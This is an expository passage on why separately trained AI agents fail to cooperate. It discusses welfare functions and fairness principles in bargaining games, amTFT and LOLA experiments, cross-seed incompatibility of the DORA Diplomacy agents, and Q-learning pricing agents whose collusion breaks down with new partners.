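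*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) paired agents trained with different random seeds in a negotiation game. It adapted the game used by Cao and colleagues so that every negotiation produced a reward. Each player asks for between 0 and 5 units of an item, and if the requests add up to more than 5, the players receive shares in proportion to their requests. Two players who both demand everything therefore get half each, whereas in the Nash demand game they would get nothing. The game can test whether agents are greedy, but not whether they can reach a deal, because its rules always produce one.

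### Is this a disagreement about fairness?

Stastny and colleagues define normative disagreement as a situation in which agents were trained separately on inconsistent welfare functions. The LOLA agents were given no welfare function. Each maximised its own reward, and all the runs used the same method, so "normative" describes their failure only in hindsight.

The researchers knew this and chose LOLA as an example of an algorithm without an explicit welfare function. In the final paper, they sorted the LOLA runs by the welfare function each run "implicitly" optimised, such as the total payoff for runs that always chose Bach. Across their bargaining games and algorithms, cross-play lowered the NormalizedScore mildly when agents shared a welfare function and strongly when they did not.

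This sorting helps predict which agents will clash, but labelling the runs "Bach" and "Stravinsky" would do the same without mentioning fairness. The fairness labels are also too easy to apply. Agents with one round of memory have only three efficient patterns, and each happens to be best according to some well-known welfare function, so any run that learned to coordinate would seem to follow a principle.

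The labels mean even less in the asymmetric version of the coin-collecting game. Most LOLA runs ended near the egalitarian outcome, and the researchers labelled those slightly closer to the highest total payoff "utilitarian". Because the difference was small, pairs of agents with different labels did not fail to agree much more often than pairs with the same label.

Stastny and colleagues predict that unmodified LOLA would also fail in symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, which supports the same conclusion, though their paper reports no experiment with that game. Every impartial welfare function gives the game's two concerts the same score, since they differ only in which player gets more. If one run settles on Bach and another on Stravinsky, their agents will clash even though no impartial welfare function distinguishes the two choices.

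Similar failures occur where fairness plays no part. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained groups of ten agents to drive to their goals on a grid, and groups from different runs settled on different sides of the road. The agents earned high rewards with their training partners and lower rewards with partners that had learned to drive on the other side.

LOLA does not reliably find the fairer split, even when one split is plainly fairer. Willi and colleagues tested a game in which one player offers to divide $10 either equally or 8 to 2, and the other can reject the unequal offer, leaving both with nothing. LOLA pairs ended up with the unequal split when η was small, and did not consistently reach the equal one even when η was large.

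Training may settle on a convention arbitrarily, but a company can still choose one deliberately when it decides which run to deploy. Suppose two companies each train 40 pairs of agents on asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky and keep the agent that earned the most in self-play. The row player's company will pick an agent that always chooses Bach, the column player's company will pick one that always chooses Stravinsky, and each could defend its choice as fair. The two agents will then choose differently in every round unless one of them gives way after a mismatch.

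## Agents trained on rival principles of fairness

A company can decide beforehand what a fair outcome would be and train its agent to aim for it, rather than leave the division to chance and deploy the run it likes best. Stastny and colleagues tested this with an algorithm that takes a welfare function as an input, so they could compare pairs of agents that shared a principle of fairness with pairs that did not.

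Unlike the LOLA agents, agents trained on different principles can meet the definition of normative disagreement, which requires inconsistent welfare functions. In the March 2021 draft by Stastny and colleagues, two welfare functions are inconsistent in a game if each has an equilibrium that is best by its standard, and pairing player 1's policy from one such equilibrium with player 2's policy from the other always gives an outcome that is not Pareto-optimal. Welfare functions can therefore differ without being inconsistent in a particular game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation is best by all the usual welfare functions.

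### Four welfare functions

Let V₁ and V₂ be the players' expected rewards from an outcome, d₁ and d₂ their payoffs at the disagreement point, and M₁ and M₂ the most each could get from any agreement. The last column of the table shows the outcome each function selects in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where both disagreement payoffs are 0.

| Welfare function | Selected outcome | In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky |
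|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Largest V₁ + V₂ | 4, 1 (always Bach) |
| Egalitarian | Largest value of the smaller gain, min(V₁ − d₁, V₂ − d₂) | 2, 2 (always Stravinsky) |
| Nash | Largest product of gains, (V₁ − d₁)(V₂ − d₂) | 3, 1.5 (half and half) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Pareto-optimal outcome where (V₁ − d₁)/(M₁ − d₁) = (V₂ − d₂)/(M₂ − d₂) | 3, 1.5 (half and half) |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could get. Here the row player could get at most 4 and the column player at most 2, and each gets three quarters of their maximum.

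The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions agree here only by coincidence. If the row player valued Bach at 6 instead of 4, the four principles would give four different answers. The utilitarian choice would still be Bach every time (6, 1), and the egalitarian choice would still be Stravinsky every time (2, 2). The Nash solution would be Bach three times out of four (5, 1.25), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would be Bach four times out of seven (about 4.29, 1.43).

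Economists compare these functions by the axioms, or general requirements, that each one meets.

| Axiom | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Yes | Weakly | Yes | Yes |
| Impartiality: swapping the players' labels changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rescaling one player's payoffs changes nothing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Removing an option that was not selected changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
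| Better options never make a player worse off | No | Yes | No | In part |

Doubling the column player's payoffs makes the two concerts' total payoffs equal, as shown earlier. It also changes the egalitarian choice from always attending Stravinsky to attending each concert half the time, but it does not change the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has a different weakness. If the friends can choose Stravinsky at most 60% of the time, the column player's best possible payoff drops from 2 to 1.6. The solution then gives Stravinsky only a third of the concerts, even though the half-and-half arrangement is still available.

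The table in Stastny and colleagues' appendix differs from this one in listing the egalitarian function as fully Pareto-optimal and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as satisfying the last axiom. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) lists weaker properties for both. According to that paper, better options can hurt a player under Kalai–Smorodinsky only if they change the other player's maximum. In the example above, raising the row player's payoff from Bach to 6 makes no option worse for either player, yet the column player's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.43 (and to 1.25 under Nash). The egalitarian function is only weakly Pareto-optimal because it ignores improvements for the better-off player. Stastny and colleagues fix this by requiring a Pareto-optimal outcome, but better options can then hurt a player. If (5, 2) is the only possible agreement, the modified rule selects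 it, but if (3, 3) also becomes possible, the rule selects that instead and player 1 loses 2.

No function in the table meets every axiom, so somebody choosing among them has to decide which axioms to give up.

### Tit-for-tat with a chosen principle

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) adapts tit-for-tat to games where cooperation is a long series of moves instead of a single labelled choice. Its algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), is designed to maximize total reward. Stastny and colleagues' version, amTFT(w), can be set to maximize any welfare function w.

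1. Self-play trains a pair of cooperative policies, one for each role, that together maximise w.
2. Further training produces a punishment policy. Lerer and Peysakhovich used ordinary selfish policies for this, while Stastny and colleagues trained a policy to make the other player's reward as low as possible.
3. During the game, the agent compares each move by the other player with the move that the cooperative policy prescribes for that player. It estimates how much the other player gained from the difference and adds this to a running total.
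4. When the total passes a threshold, the agent calculates how many rounds of punishment would cost the other player more than it gained. It punishes for that many rounds, resets the total to zero and goes back to cooperating.

The other player's gain from a single move is D = Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, a*), where a is the move that player made in situation s, a* is the cooperative move, and Q₂ is the reward the player can expect if it makes the given move and both sides cooperate afterwards. The punishment must reduce that player's reward by more than α times the running total of these gains, where α is greater than 1.

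In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, a player that defects against a cooperator gets 0 instead of −1, a gain of 1. Each round of mutual defection that follows gives it 1 less than mutual cooperation would. If α is 1.5, two rounds of punishment are enough to ensure that the player no longer gains by defecting.

The method worked well in the original Coin Game, for which Lerer and Peysakhovich designed it. Players earn a point for any coin they take, but the other player loses two points if the coin is that player's colour. Two amTFT agents averaged 63 points each, close to the 68 of agents that always cooperated, while selfish agents averaged 2. A partner facing amTFT scored 33 points more by cooperating than by defecting. Against an unconditional cooperator, defecting was better by 41 points.

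These results depend on Lerer and Peysakhovich's explicit assumption that any cooperative policy for one player works with any cooperative policy for the other, and that all such pairs divide the total reward in the same way. Otherwise, the agents must also settle how to split the gains, a question Lerer and Peysakhovich considered important but beyond the scope of their work. The two researchers also suggested that a designer could replace the total reward with another objective. Stastny and colleagues did so, then tested the algorithm in games where the assumption fails.

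### Same principle, different principle

One of the two functions in these experiments was utilitarian. The other, which Stastny and colleagues call inequity-averse, starts from the same total and subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards:

w(IA) = V₁ + V₂ − β × (expected size of e₁ − e₂)

Each e is a running score of one player's recent rewards. After every round, the old score shrinks by a fixed factor and the new reward r is added, so e(new) = γλ × e(old) + r. Here γ is the usual discount on future rewards, set to 0.96 in these experiments. The parameter λ sets how quickly past rewards fade, and β sets how much inequality counts.

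With a small β, this function behaves like the utilitarian one. If λ were 0, so that only the current round counted, a round of Bach would score 5 − 3β and a round of Stravinsky would score 4. Stravinsky would score higher whenever β was above 1/3. A longer memory lowers that threshold because the gap builds up over rounds. "Inequity-averse" therefore covers a range of trade-offs, and two companies that both adopted the principle could set β on different sides of the threshold.

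In their draft, Stastny and colleagues said they chose these two functions largely for convenience. Both can be split into a score for each step, as standard reinforcement learning requires, while the Nash product is harder to split this way. The experiments therefore test two principles that are easy to train, which may not be the ones companies would choose.

The draft reports these average payoffs for asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, over 40 training runs:

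| Pairing | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both utilitarian, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both inequity-averse, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Utilitarian agents from different runs matched in about 97% of rounds, and inequity-averse agents matched in all of them. The LOLA agents in the same draft, which had no stated principle, clashed with agents from other runs in about 55% of rounds. A shared welfare function thus helped separately trained agents agree more often than self-play alone did.

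Agents with different principles never chose the same option, whichever player held which principle, and the running total kept either from reacting. For example, a utilitarian row agent goes to Bach and expects its partner there. The partner goes to Stravinsky and gets 0 instead of 1, so the row agent counts no gain for its partner and does not punish it. Stastny and colleagues think it is right not to punish here, since holding a different principle is not cheating. But amTFT(w) can only cooperate on its own terms or punish, so the agent goes to Bach again.

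The researchers obtained the near-perfect score for a shared principle after discarding utilitarian runs that had learned to choose Stravinsky in self-play. Training on a welfare function therefore does not guarantee the outcome that the function ranks highest. If two companies had agreed on the utilitarian function and deployed whatever agents training produced, one of them might have had an agent that always chose Stravinsky, the egalitarian concert.

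### The asymmetric bargaining Coin Game

In Bach or Stravinsky, nobody can gain by cheating. Stastny and colleagues built a second game that combines a dispute over fairness with a temptation to defect. A red player and a blue player move around a grid on which two coins appear at a time. The players can collect a Cooperation coin only by stepping onto it together. A player can collect a Disagreement coin alone, but only if it matches that player's colour.

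The total reward is highest if the players always go for the Cooperation coin, but one of them benefits more from this than the other. Under a principle that gives weight to equality, the disadvantaged player can therefore take a Disagreement coin now and then without retaliation. An agent punishes by waiting instead of collecting coins, which can reduce both players' rewards to zero.

This is the game behind the scores of 0.12 and 0.92 given earlier. Out of a best possible 1, the four pairings had these NormalizedScores:

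| | Utilitarian | Inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The original table does not label the rows and columns by player, so it is unclear which role held which principle in the two mixed pairings. Judging by the rules of the game, the pairing that scored 0.12 probably had a utilitarian advantaged player and an inequity-averse disadvantaged player. In that pairing, the disadvantaged player will sometimes leave the Cooperation coin and take a Disagreement coin, which its principle permits. If the Cooperation coin would have given it 1 and the Disagreement coin gives it 2, the utilitarian agent records a gain of 1. After a few such coins, the running total passes the threshold and punishment begins.

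When the principles are swapped, the disadvantaged player is utilitarian, so it heads for every Cooperation coin and never takes the extra coins that its partner would have tolerated. Neither agent sees the other gain by departing from the plan, so neither punishes. This is probably the pairing that scored 0.92.

On this reading, the agents fail to reach a deal when each follows the principle that favours its own company, and succeed when each follows the principle that favours the other company. Companies seem more likely to choose the principle that favours them, so the average of the two cells, 0.52, probably understates how serious the problem would be in practice. The high score also doesn't reflect that the disadvantaged player's company gets the division that suits its counterpart best.

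Generosity helps in this game because the players can leave a Disagreement coin alone and still cooperate. It doesn't help in Bach or Stravinsky, where an inequity-averse row agent chooses Stravinsky for its partner's sake and a utilitarian column agent chooses Bach, so each ends up alone at the concert the other prefers.

Stastny and colleagues observed amTFT(w) agents in the coin game treating some of their partners' moves as defection, even though those moves served an impartial welfare function. This happened because amTFT judges defection by how much a partner gains rather than by whether it makes the expected moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich designed it this way so that it would tolerate a partner that cooperated in an unfamiliar way, which works if every way of cooperating gives the partner the same reward. When principles differ, a partner can follow its own principle and still earn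 more than the other principle allows, and amTFT's running total of the partner's gains cannot distinguish this from defection.

Lerer and Peysakhovich estimated a partner's gain by simulating many continuations of the game. Stastny and colleagues found that long simulations were so noisy that agents punished partners without cause, and therefore compared only immediate rewards. This prevents many false alarms, but not those that arise when the partner follows a different principle of fairness, because the partner really has gained.

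### How fair aims lead to failed deals

Stastny and colleagues argue from results like these that work on social dilemmas misses a problem for Cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can reach mutual benefit. Asymmetric games have no single impartial answer, so principals may reasonably prefer different answers, and training fixes the choice before the agents meet. Agents that each aim for a fair outcome can therefore fail to reach any agreement.

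The concert example shows that impartial welfare functions disagree in asymmetric games, but the extent of the disagreement is harder to measure. Stastny and colleagues suggest the difference between the best utilitarian score and the best egalitarian score as one indicator. However, this difference is 1 even in the pure coordination game, where the best total is 2, the best minimum is 1 and there is no disagreement. A more informative measure is how much each side's favourite outcome loses by the other side's standard, which is 20% for Stravinsky and 50% for Bach, as calculated earlier.

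The disagreement can also disappear if the players can pay each other. If the payoffs are in dollars, the friends could go to Bach, where the total is $5, and the row player could pay the other $1.50, leaving each with $2.50. None of the four welfare functions ranks any other outcome higher. Neither test game allows payments, but many commercial deals do, so the argument applies best where the parties are dividing something other than money.

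Researchers disagree about which principle of fairness to use. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) treats the Nash solution as the benchmark that a trustworthy system should reach. Han and colleagues, who study how one prediction model should serve several groups of people, prefer Kalai–Smorodinsky when the groups differ in how much they stand to gain, but add that no criterion is best in every setting. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) calls fairness context dependent and compares all four solutions without settling on one. The experimental evidence on which welfare functions people in general prefer is inconclusive, according to a draft by Stastny and colleagues.

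Even two companies that want to avoid inequality may measure it differently. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, the prisoner with the conviction gets six years and the other gets one. An agent that compares raw payoffs will treat this as unfair, even though both cooperated, and the worse-off agent may defect to close the gap. Demir and colleagues instead compare each player's payoff with the range of payoffs available to that player, and by that measure the two do equally well.

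The same correction would change the result in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. Stravinsky gives both players an equal raw payoff of 2. But 2 is half of the row player's maximum and all of the column player's, so an agent that compares payoffs with each player's range would prefer to alternate between Bach and Stravinsky. If its partner always chose Stravinsky, the two would fail to coordinate in half the rounds.

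A company that builds its negotiator on a language model also inherits some view of fairness, which may be one it never considered. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) asked language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to divide goods among people. Human participants in earlier research had cared a good deal about everyone receiving equal value. The models more often chose divisions in which nobody would prefer somebody else's share, and they accepted large inequalities. GPT-4o came closer to human choices than the other models when it selected from a list. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may choose differently.

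Each company may instead defend whichever principle of fairness benefits it most, as it might when choosing among finished training runs. Agents would then be more likely to fail to agree than if the companies sincerely disagreed about fairness, though "normative" would also be a less accurate description of the disagreement.

Training fixes the choice of welfare function in amTFT(w), which uses a single function throughout. This does not hold for all learning agents, since a designer can give an agent several functions to switch between or let it continue learning after deployment.

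The zero payoffs are enough to establish that fair-minded agents can fail, but the experiments do not show how often they would. In one game the agents have two options per round, and in the other they chase coins on a small grid. When the agents held different principles, the results ranged from complete failure to a score of 0.92, depending on the game and on which agent held which principle.

### Could everyone adopt the Nash solution?

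If agents fail to agree because they follow different principles, companies could settle on one, and the Nash solution is the obvious candidate. It is the only solution that meets the first four axioms in the table above when the possible payoffs form a convex set, as they do if players can mix agreements by tossing a shared coin. Models of actual haggling also support it, because when two players take turns making offers, their agreement approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient.

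The Nash solution also suits trained agents because it does not depend on the scale of each agent's reward, which a company chooses. If a company multiplied its agent's reward by ten, its interests would count ten times as much under the utilitarian function, but it would gain nothing under the Nash solution.

Companies that adopted the standard would also have reason to keep it. If the column player's agent alternates between the concerts and the row player's agent always chooses Bach, the two match only half the time, and the row player gets 2 a round instead of 3. Likewise, the column player would get 1 a round instead of 1.5 if its agent always chose Stravinsky while the row player's agent alternated.

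But the companies first have to agree on the standard. The row player's company would prefer a utilitarian standard, which gives it 4 rather than the 3 it would get under Nash. The column player's company would prefer an egalitarian standard, which gives it 2 rather than 1.5. Choosing a standard is therefore another bargaining problem with the same conflict of interests, although people may find it easier to resolve in a meeting than their agents do in play. Companies that bargain in many markets, sometimes on the favoured side and sometimes not, would have more reason to accept a common rule.

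The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution remains a serious rival to the Nash solution, since neither depends on the units used to measure payoffs. In the game where Bach is worth 6 to the row player, the Nash solution selects Bach in 75% of rounds and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects it in 57%. Even with the best coordination those targets allow, agents trained on the two solutions would go to different concerts in about 18% of rounds. That is much better than never matching, so partial agreement on principles could still prevent most of the damage.

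Agents that use the same fairness formula must also agree on its inputs. Stastny and colleagues assumed that each agent knew the other's rewards, which amTFT(w) needs during play to work out what a partner has gained. They acknowledge that real companies may not have the same model of the situation and have reasons to misreport their preferences. A company can gain by misreporting under the Nash solution because the solution depends on the disagreement point. If the row player's company could earn 1 without a deal, its Nash payoff in the original game would rise from 3 to 3.5, so it benefits from claiming such an alternative whether or not it has one. If the other company does not believe the claim, one agent will aim for Bach in 75% of rounds and the other in 50%. They will then clash in at least a quarter of rounds, even though both follow the Nash solution exactly.

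## Two training runs of a Diplomacy agent

The agents in Stastny and colleagues' experiments had only a few options at a time, but a player in the board game Diplomacy often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a single turn. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a Diplomacy agent called DORA entirely by self-play. When they ran the training twice with different random seeds, each agent did badly among copies of the other.

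### Bargaining without messages

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres on a map. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each centre, and a player who gains 18 centres wins outright. If the remaining players agree to a draw, each player's score is the square of its number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. The scores always add up to 1, so one player's score can rise only if another's falls. In the "no-press" version, the players cannot send each other messages.

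Even with a fixed total, players need allies, as *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out, because two players who work together can take centres from a third. Suppose France has an army in Burgundy and Austria has one in Tyrolia. Both regions border Munich, where a German army is defending a supply centre. One army cannot drive out another on its own, but it can if a second army supports it. All players reveal their orders at the same time, and a support order works only if it exactly matches the move that the other army makes. If nobody helps Germany, the possible results are:

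| | Austria attacks | Austria supports France |
|---|---|---|
| France attacks | Germany keeps Munich | France takes Munich |
| France supports Austria | Austria takes Munich | Germany keeps Munich |

France and Austria both benefit from a weaker Germany, but only the player whose army enters Munich gets the centre. Their choice is therefore much like the one in Bach or Stravinsky. The players also have to decide first which region to attack and whom to ally with, and they can communicate only through their orders.

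### How DORA chooses its orders

DORA combines two neural networks with a search. The value network estimates each player's final score from a given position, and the proposal network suggests orders. During training, the program samples 250 suggestions per player each turn and keeps the 50 most likely. It then looks for an approximate Nash equilibrium among them by simulating the turn 256 times. After each simulation, it raises the probability of orders that would have done better against the other players' choices.

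The proposal network may overlook good orders, so the program also makes small changes to promising ones, such as giving new orders to a few neighbouring units. It adds a changed version to the list if it would do clearly better. The agent plays its own part of the resulting equilibrium, and both networks learn from the results of the search.

A DORA agent's search calculates an equilibrium for all seven players. The agent then chooses its orders as if the other six will follow that equilibrium, even when it has not trained with them. This works in self-play, but agents from another training run may have learned to support a different attack.

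### One agent among six

To compare two agents, Bakhtin and colleagues had one copy of the first play against six copies of the second, and then reversed the roles. A lone agent that is as good as the other six and compatible with them should score 1/7, or 14.3%.

The tests also included SearchBot, an earlier program that learned from human games and searches for an equilibrium each turn. Another agent, called the "human-start agent" here, began with networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play.

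| Agent A | Agent B | A alone among six Bs | B alone among six As |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | DORA, second run | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |

The bottom row shows a difference in strength, since the human-start agent does very well among SearchBots and SearchBot does very badly among human-start agents. In the other rows, the lone agent scores below 14.3% whichever agent it is. If the first DORA run had simply produced a better player than the second, one copy of that player should have scored above 14.3% among six copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that different runs may settle on different equilibria.

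These scores measure how much an agent loses by being the outsider. When the lone DORA agent scores 3.2%, the other six average 16.1%, slightly more than they would get among themselves. In ordinary bargaining, both sides can lose from a failure to agree, but here the seven scores always add up to 100%, so the wasted-surplus rate cannot be applied to the game as a whole.

### The two-player version

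Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA on a two-player version with the same map and rules, France against Austria. They invited top players of this version to practise against the agent as much as they liked and then play it in official games. Five accepted, including the highest-ranked player on a popular Diplomacy website, and none had a winning record against it. DORA averaged 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck.

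The training method can therefore handle the enormous number of possible orders and produce excellent play without human examples. The seven-player DORA was a separate agent with a smaller network, so it may not have played as well. But weak play by DORA would not explain why SearchBot scored only 1.1% among six DORA agents.

With two players and a fixed total, separately trained agents have no need to agree on an equilibrium. Let u(x, y) be player 1's payoff when the players use policies x and y, so that player 2's payoff is −u(x, y). Suppose one run reaches the equilibrium (x, y) and another reaches (x′, y′). Neither player can gain by switching away from an equilibrium, which gives:

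u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y)

The first step holds because player 2 cannot gain by switching from y to y′ in the first equilibrium. The second holds because player 1 cannot gain by switching from x′ to x in the second equilibrium, and the other two follow in the same way. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal. Player 1's policy from one run therefore does as well against player 2's policy from the other run, and these cross-run pairs are also equilibria.

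This guarantee applies to exact equilibria, but DORA only approximates one. Although the two-player agent succeeded against people, a program that Bakhtin and colleagues trained specifically to beat it won 90.5% of the games.

With three or more players, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the players' total payoff is fixed. Suppose three players each name one of the others. If two name each other, they gain 1 each and the third loses 2. In one run, players 1 and 2 learn to name each other, while in another, players 2 and 3 do. Both outcomes are equilibria because no player can do better by changing only its own choice. But if player 1 from the first run meets players 2 and 3 from the second, it loses 2 instead of gaining 1.

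Brown and Sandholm (2019) give another example, in which players choose points on a ring and want to be as far apart as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many of them, so players who each work out an equilibrium separately will probably choose points that are not evenly spaced.

Self-play can work in practice with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm's program, Pluribus, learned six-player poker largely through self-play without human data and beat elite professionals. But poker players compete almost entirely on their own, whereas Diplomacy players make little progress without allies.

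### Training that stays close to human play

If self-play can settle on any of many equilibria, developers can try to steer it towards the one that people use, but starting from human play is not enough. In the 2021 experiments, the human-start agent scored 36.3% among SearchBots after 50,000 training updates but only 28.4% after 300,000. Bakhtin and colleagues had kept the orders proposed during this agent's training close to human play. When they let the proposals change as well, the score after 300,000 updates was 18.6%.

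Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore penalised departures from human play throughout training. They first trained a policy τ to imitate people, using about 46,000 online games. In the search, each player i then maximises:

expected score − λ × D(πᵢ, τᵢ)

Here D measures how far the player's policy πᵢ is from the imitation policy τᵢ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. When λ is zero, the player maximizes only its score, while a very large λ makes it imitate people. During the search, the program draws a random λ for each player to represent people who differ in how closely they follow common habits. The agent itself plays with a low λ, which lets it look for strong moves against human-like opponents.

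The researchers trained two versions of the agent, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, with different ranges of λ. They compared these with a retrained DORA and with BRBot, which had trained against six simulated players that only imitated people. In one test, they filled the seven seats at random from a group of agents based on human play. In the other, a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, each game had one agent and six people who did not know which player was the agent.

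| Agent | Score among other agents | Score among people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | 13% | 13% |

Each agent played 50 tournament games, with standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points, so the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot in games with people could be due to chance. The gap between them in games with other agents is much clearer. Among participants who played at least five games, Diplodocus-High had the highest skill rating and DORA ranked 32nd out of 43.

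DORA scored 13% among people, which is close to average and higher than either DORA run scored among copies of the other. The comparison is loose, since the tournament included beginners and used a retrained agent. Still, sharing a training method does not seem to have helped either run cooperate with the other.

Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent had played them. All three rated DORA poorly, and one noted that it made avoidable blunders even when working alone. Weak play therefore probably explains some of its trouble with people.

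The experts generally had a higher opinion of Diplodocus, but one said that Diplodocus-High often kept proposing its favourite alliance after the other player had declined. According to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Diplodocus committed itself when playing Germany by building mostly fleets. This left its border with France exposed, but most French players did not attack because they saw no threat in a German navy. The other player could see this commitment on the board and respond to it, unlike the hidden commitments that training can create.

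Later work continued to use human play as a guide. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model towards an equilibrium that also stays close to human play. In a group of five agents, the model scored 23.0%, compared with 20.8% for Cicero, Meta's agent for Diplomacy with messages, and 5.7% for DORA. Cicero also does well with unfamiliar people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that it scored over twice the human average in an online league.

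These tests used unfamiliar partners, but they do not show whether agents from two runs of the same human-guided method would be compatible. They might well be, since both would stay close to the same record of human play. Bakhtin and colleagues did not report such a test for Diplodocus in 2022, and Xu and colleagues did not repeat the cross-seed test either. The approach also needs a large record of human play, which may not exist for a new kind of negotiation.

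### Matching orders or dividing gains?

The evidence from DORA comes from two training runs. The scores of 7.5% and 3.2% have standard errors of 1.0 and 0.7 percentage points, so luck in the games is very unlikely to explain why both are below 14.3%. But these errors do not include variation between training runs, and a third run might have worked well with one of the first two, or with neither. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) used ten training runs for each method, because a single run does not show how much of its result is due to the method. Repeating DORA's training ten times would have taken a lot of computing, since the two-player agent alone took 192 graphics processors about a week.

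As with the LOLA agents, this is not a case of normative disagreement, because nobody gave the agents a principle of fairness. The utilitarian function could not have helped them choose between outcomes anyway, because the total score is the same in every outcome.

It is less clear whether the agents disagreed about how to divide the gains or only failed to match their orders. In the Munich example, France and Austria might fail because each run has a different habit about who takes the centre, which would be a bargaining failure. In other positions, the failure might be closer to the lever game, because each run has learned to attack a different region even though both allies would be equally happy with either target.

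The final scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart. A researcher would have to count how often the agents supported moves that nobody made, and check whether the players would have gained different amounts from each plan. One expert who reviewed DORA's play thought it often gave bad support orders and attacked too many players at once, while another thought its support orders were good but that it misjudged what people would do. Both comments fit an agent that expects others to follow habits they do not have, but they describe games with people, and the two DORA runs may have failed in a different way.

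## Pricing algorithms that collude only with their training partner

DORA's neural networks are too large for a researcher to read off what each agent expected of the others. Some simpler pricing agents store their whole policy in a table with a few hundred entries, so it is possible to trace what any two of them would do from every starting point. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) used such agents in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* to test whether sellers that had learned to keep prices high together could still do so with a new rival. Economists call keeping prices high together collusion, even when the sellers never exchange a message.

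### Two sellers and a table of prices

The simulated market comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*. In each round, two sellers set their prices at the same time, and buyers choose one of the two products or neither. Seller i's share of the buyers is:

qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Each unit costs 1 to make, so the seller's profit is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. The formula gives these profits per round:

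| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the equilibrium of a single round | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both charge 1.92, as a monopolist would | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.66, seller 2 charges 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Sellers are tempted to undercut each other, just as players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are tempted to defect. But the sellers have 15 prices to choose from (20 in Eschenbaum and colleagues' version), so they also have to coordinate on one.

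Each seller learns by Q-learning. For every pair of prices s from the previous round, and every price p it could charge next, it keeps an estimate Q(s, p) of its future profit. After each round, it adjusts one estimate:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [profit + δ × highest Q(s′, p′)]

Here s′ is the new pair of prices, α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on future profit. The seller normally charges the price with the highest estimate, but early in training it often tries prices at random. With 15 prices there are 225 states, and the finished policy lists one response for each.

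The collusion index measures how much of the possible extra profit the sellers achieve:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 at the competitive equilibrium and 1 when the sellers earn the highest joint profit. If we take the competitive profits as the disagreement point, it equals 1 minus the wasted-surplus rate.

### Swapping partners

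Calvano and colleagues had already noticed that collusion depended on the partner. Their sellers averaged an index of 0.85 in training, but this fell to about 0.2 when the researchers gave them new rivals. The index then rose again because the sellers were still learning.

Eschenbaum and colleagues trained pairs of sellers with different random seeds, stopped all learning, and then paired sellers from different runs. Collusion consistently broke down, and on average the sellers went back to competitive prices, even though their new partners had learned with the same algorithm in the same market.

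A larger test gave much the same result. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of agents and used an index based on prices instead of profits. The average index fell from 0.67 with the training partner to 0.13 across 2,000 random pairings of agents that had not trained together. Few of these pairings were close to the average, since many prices were at the lowest level available and the rest were spread widely above it. In about 7% of the pairings, the agents charged less than the competitive price.

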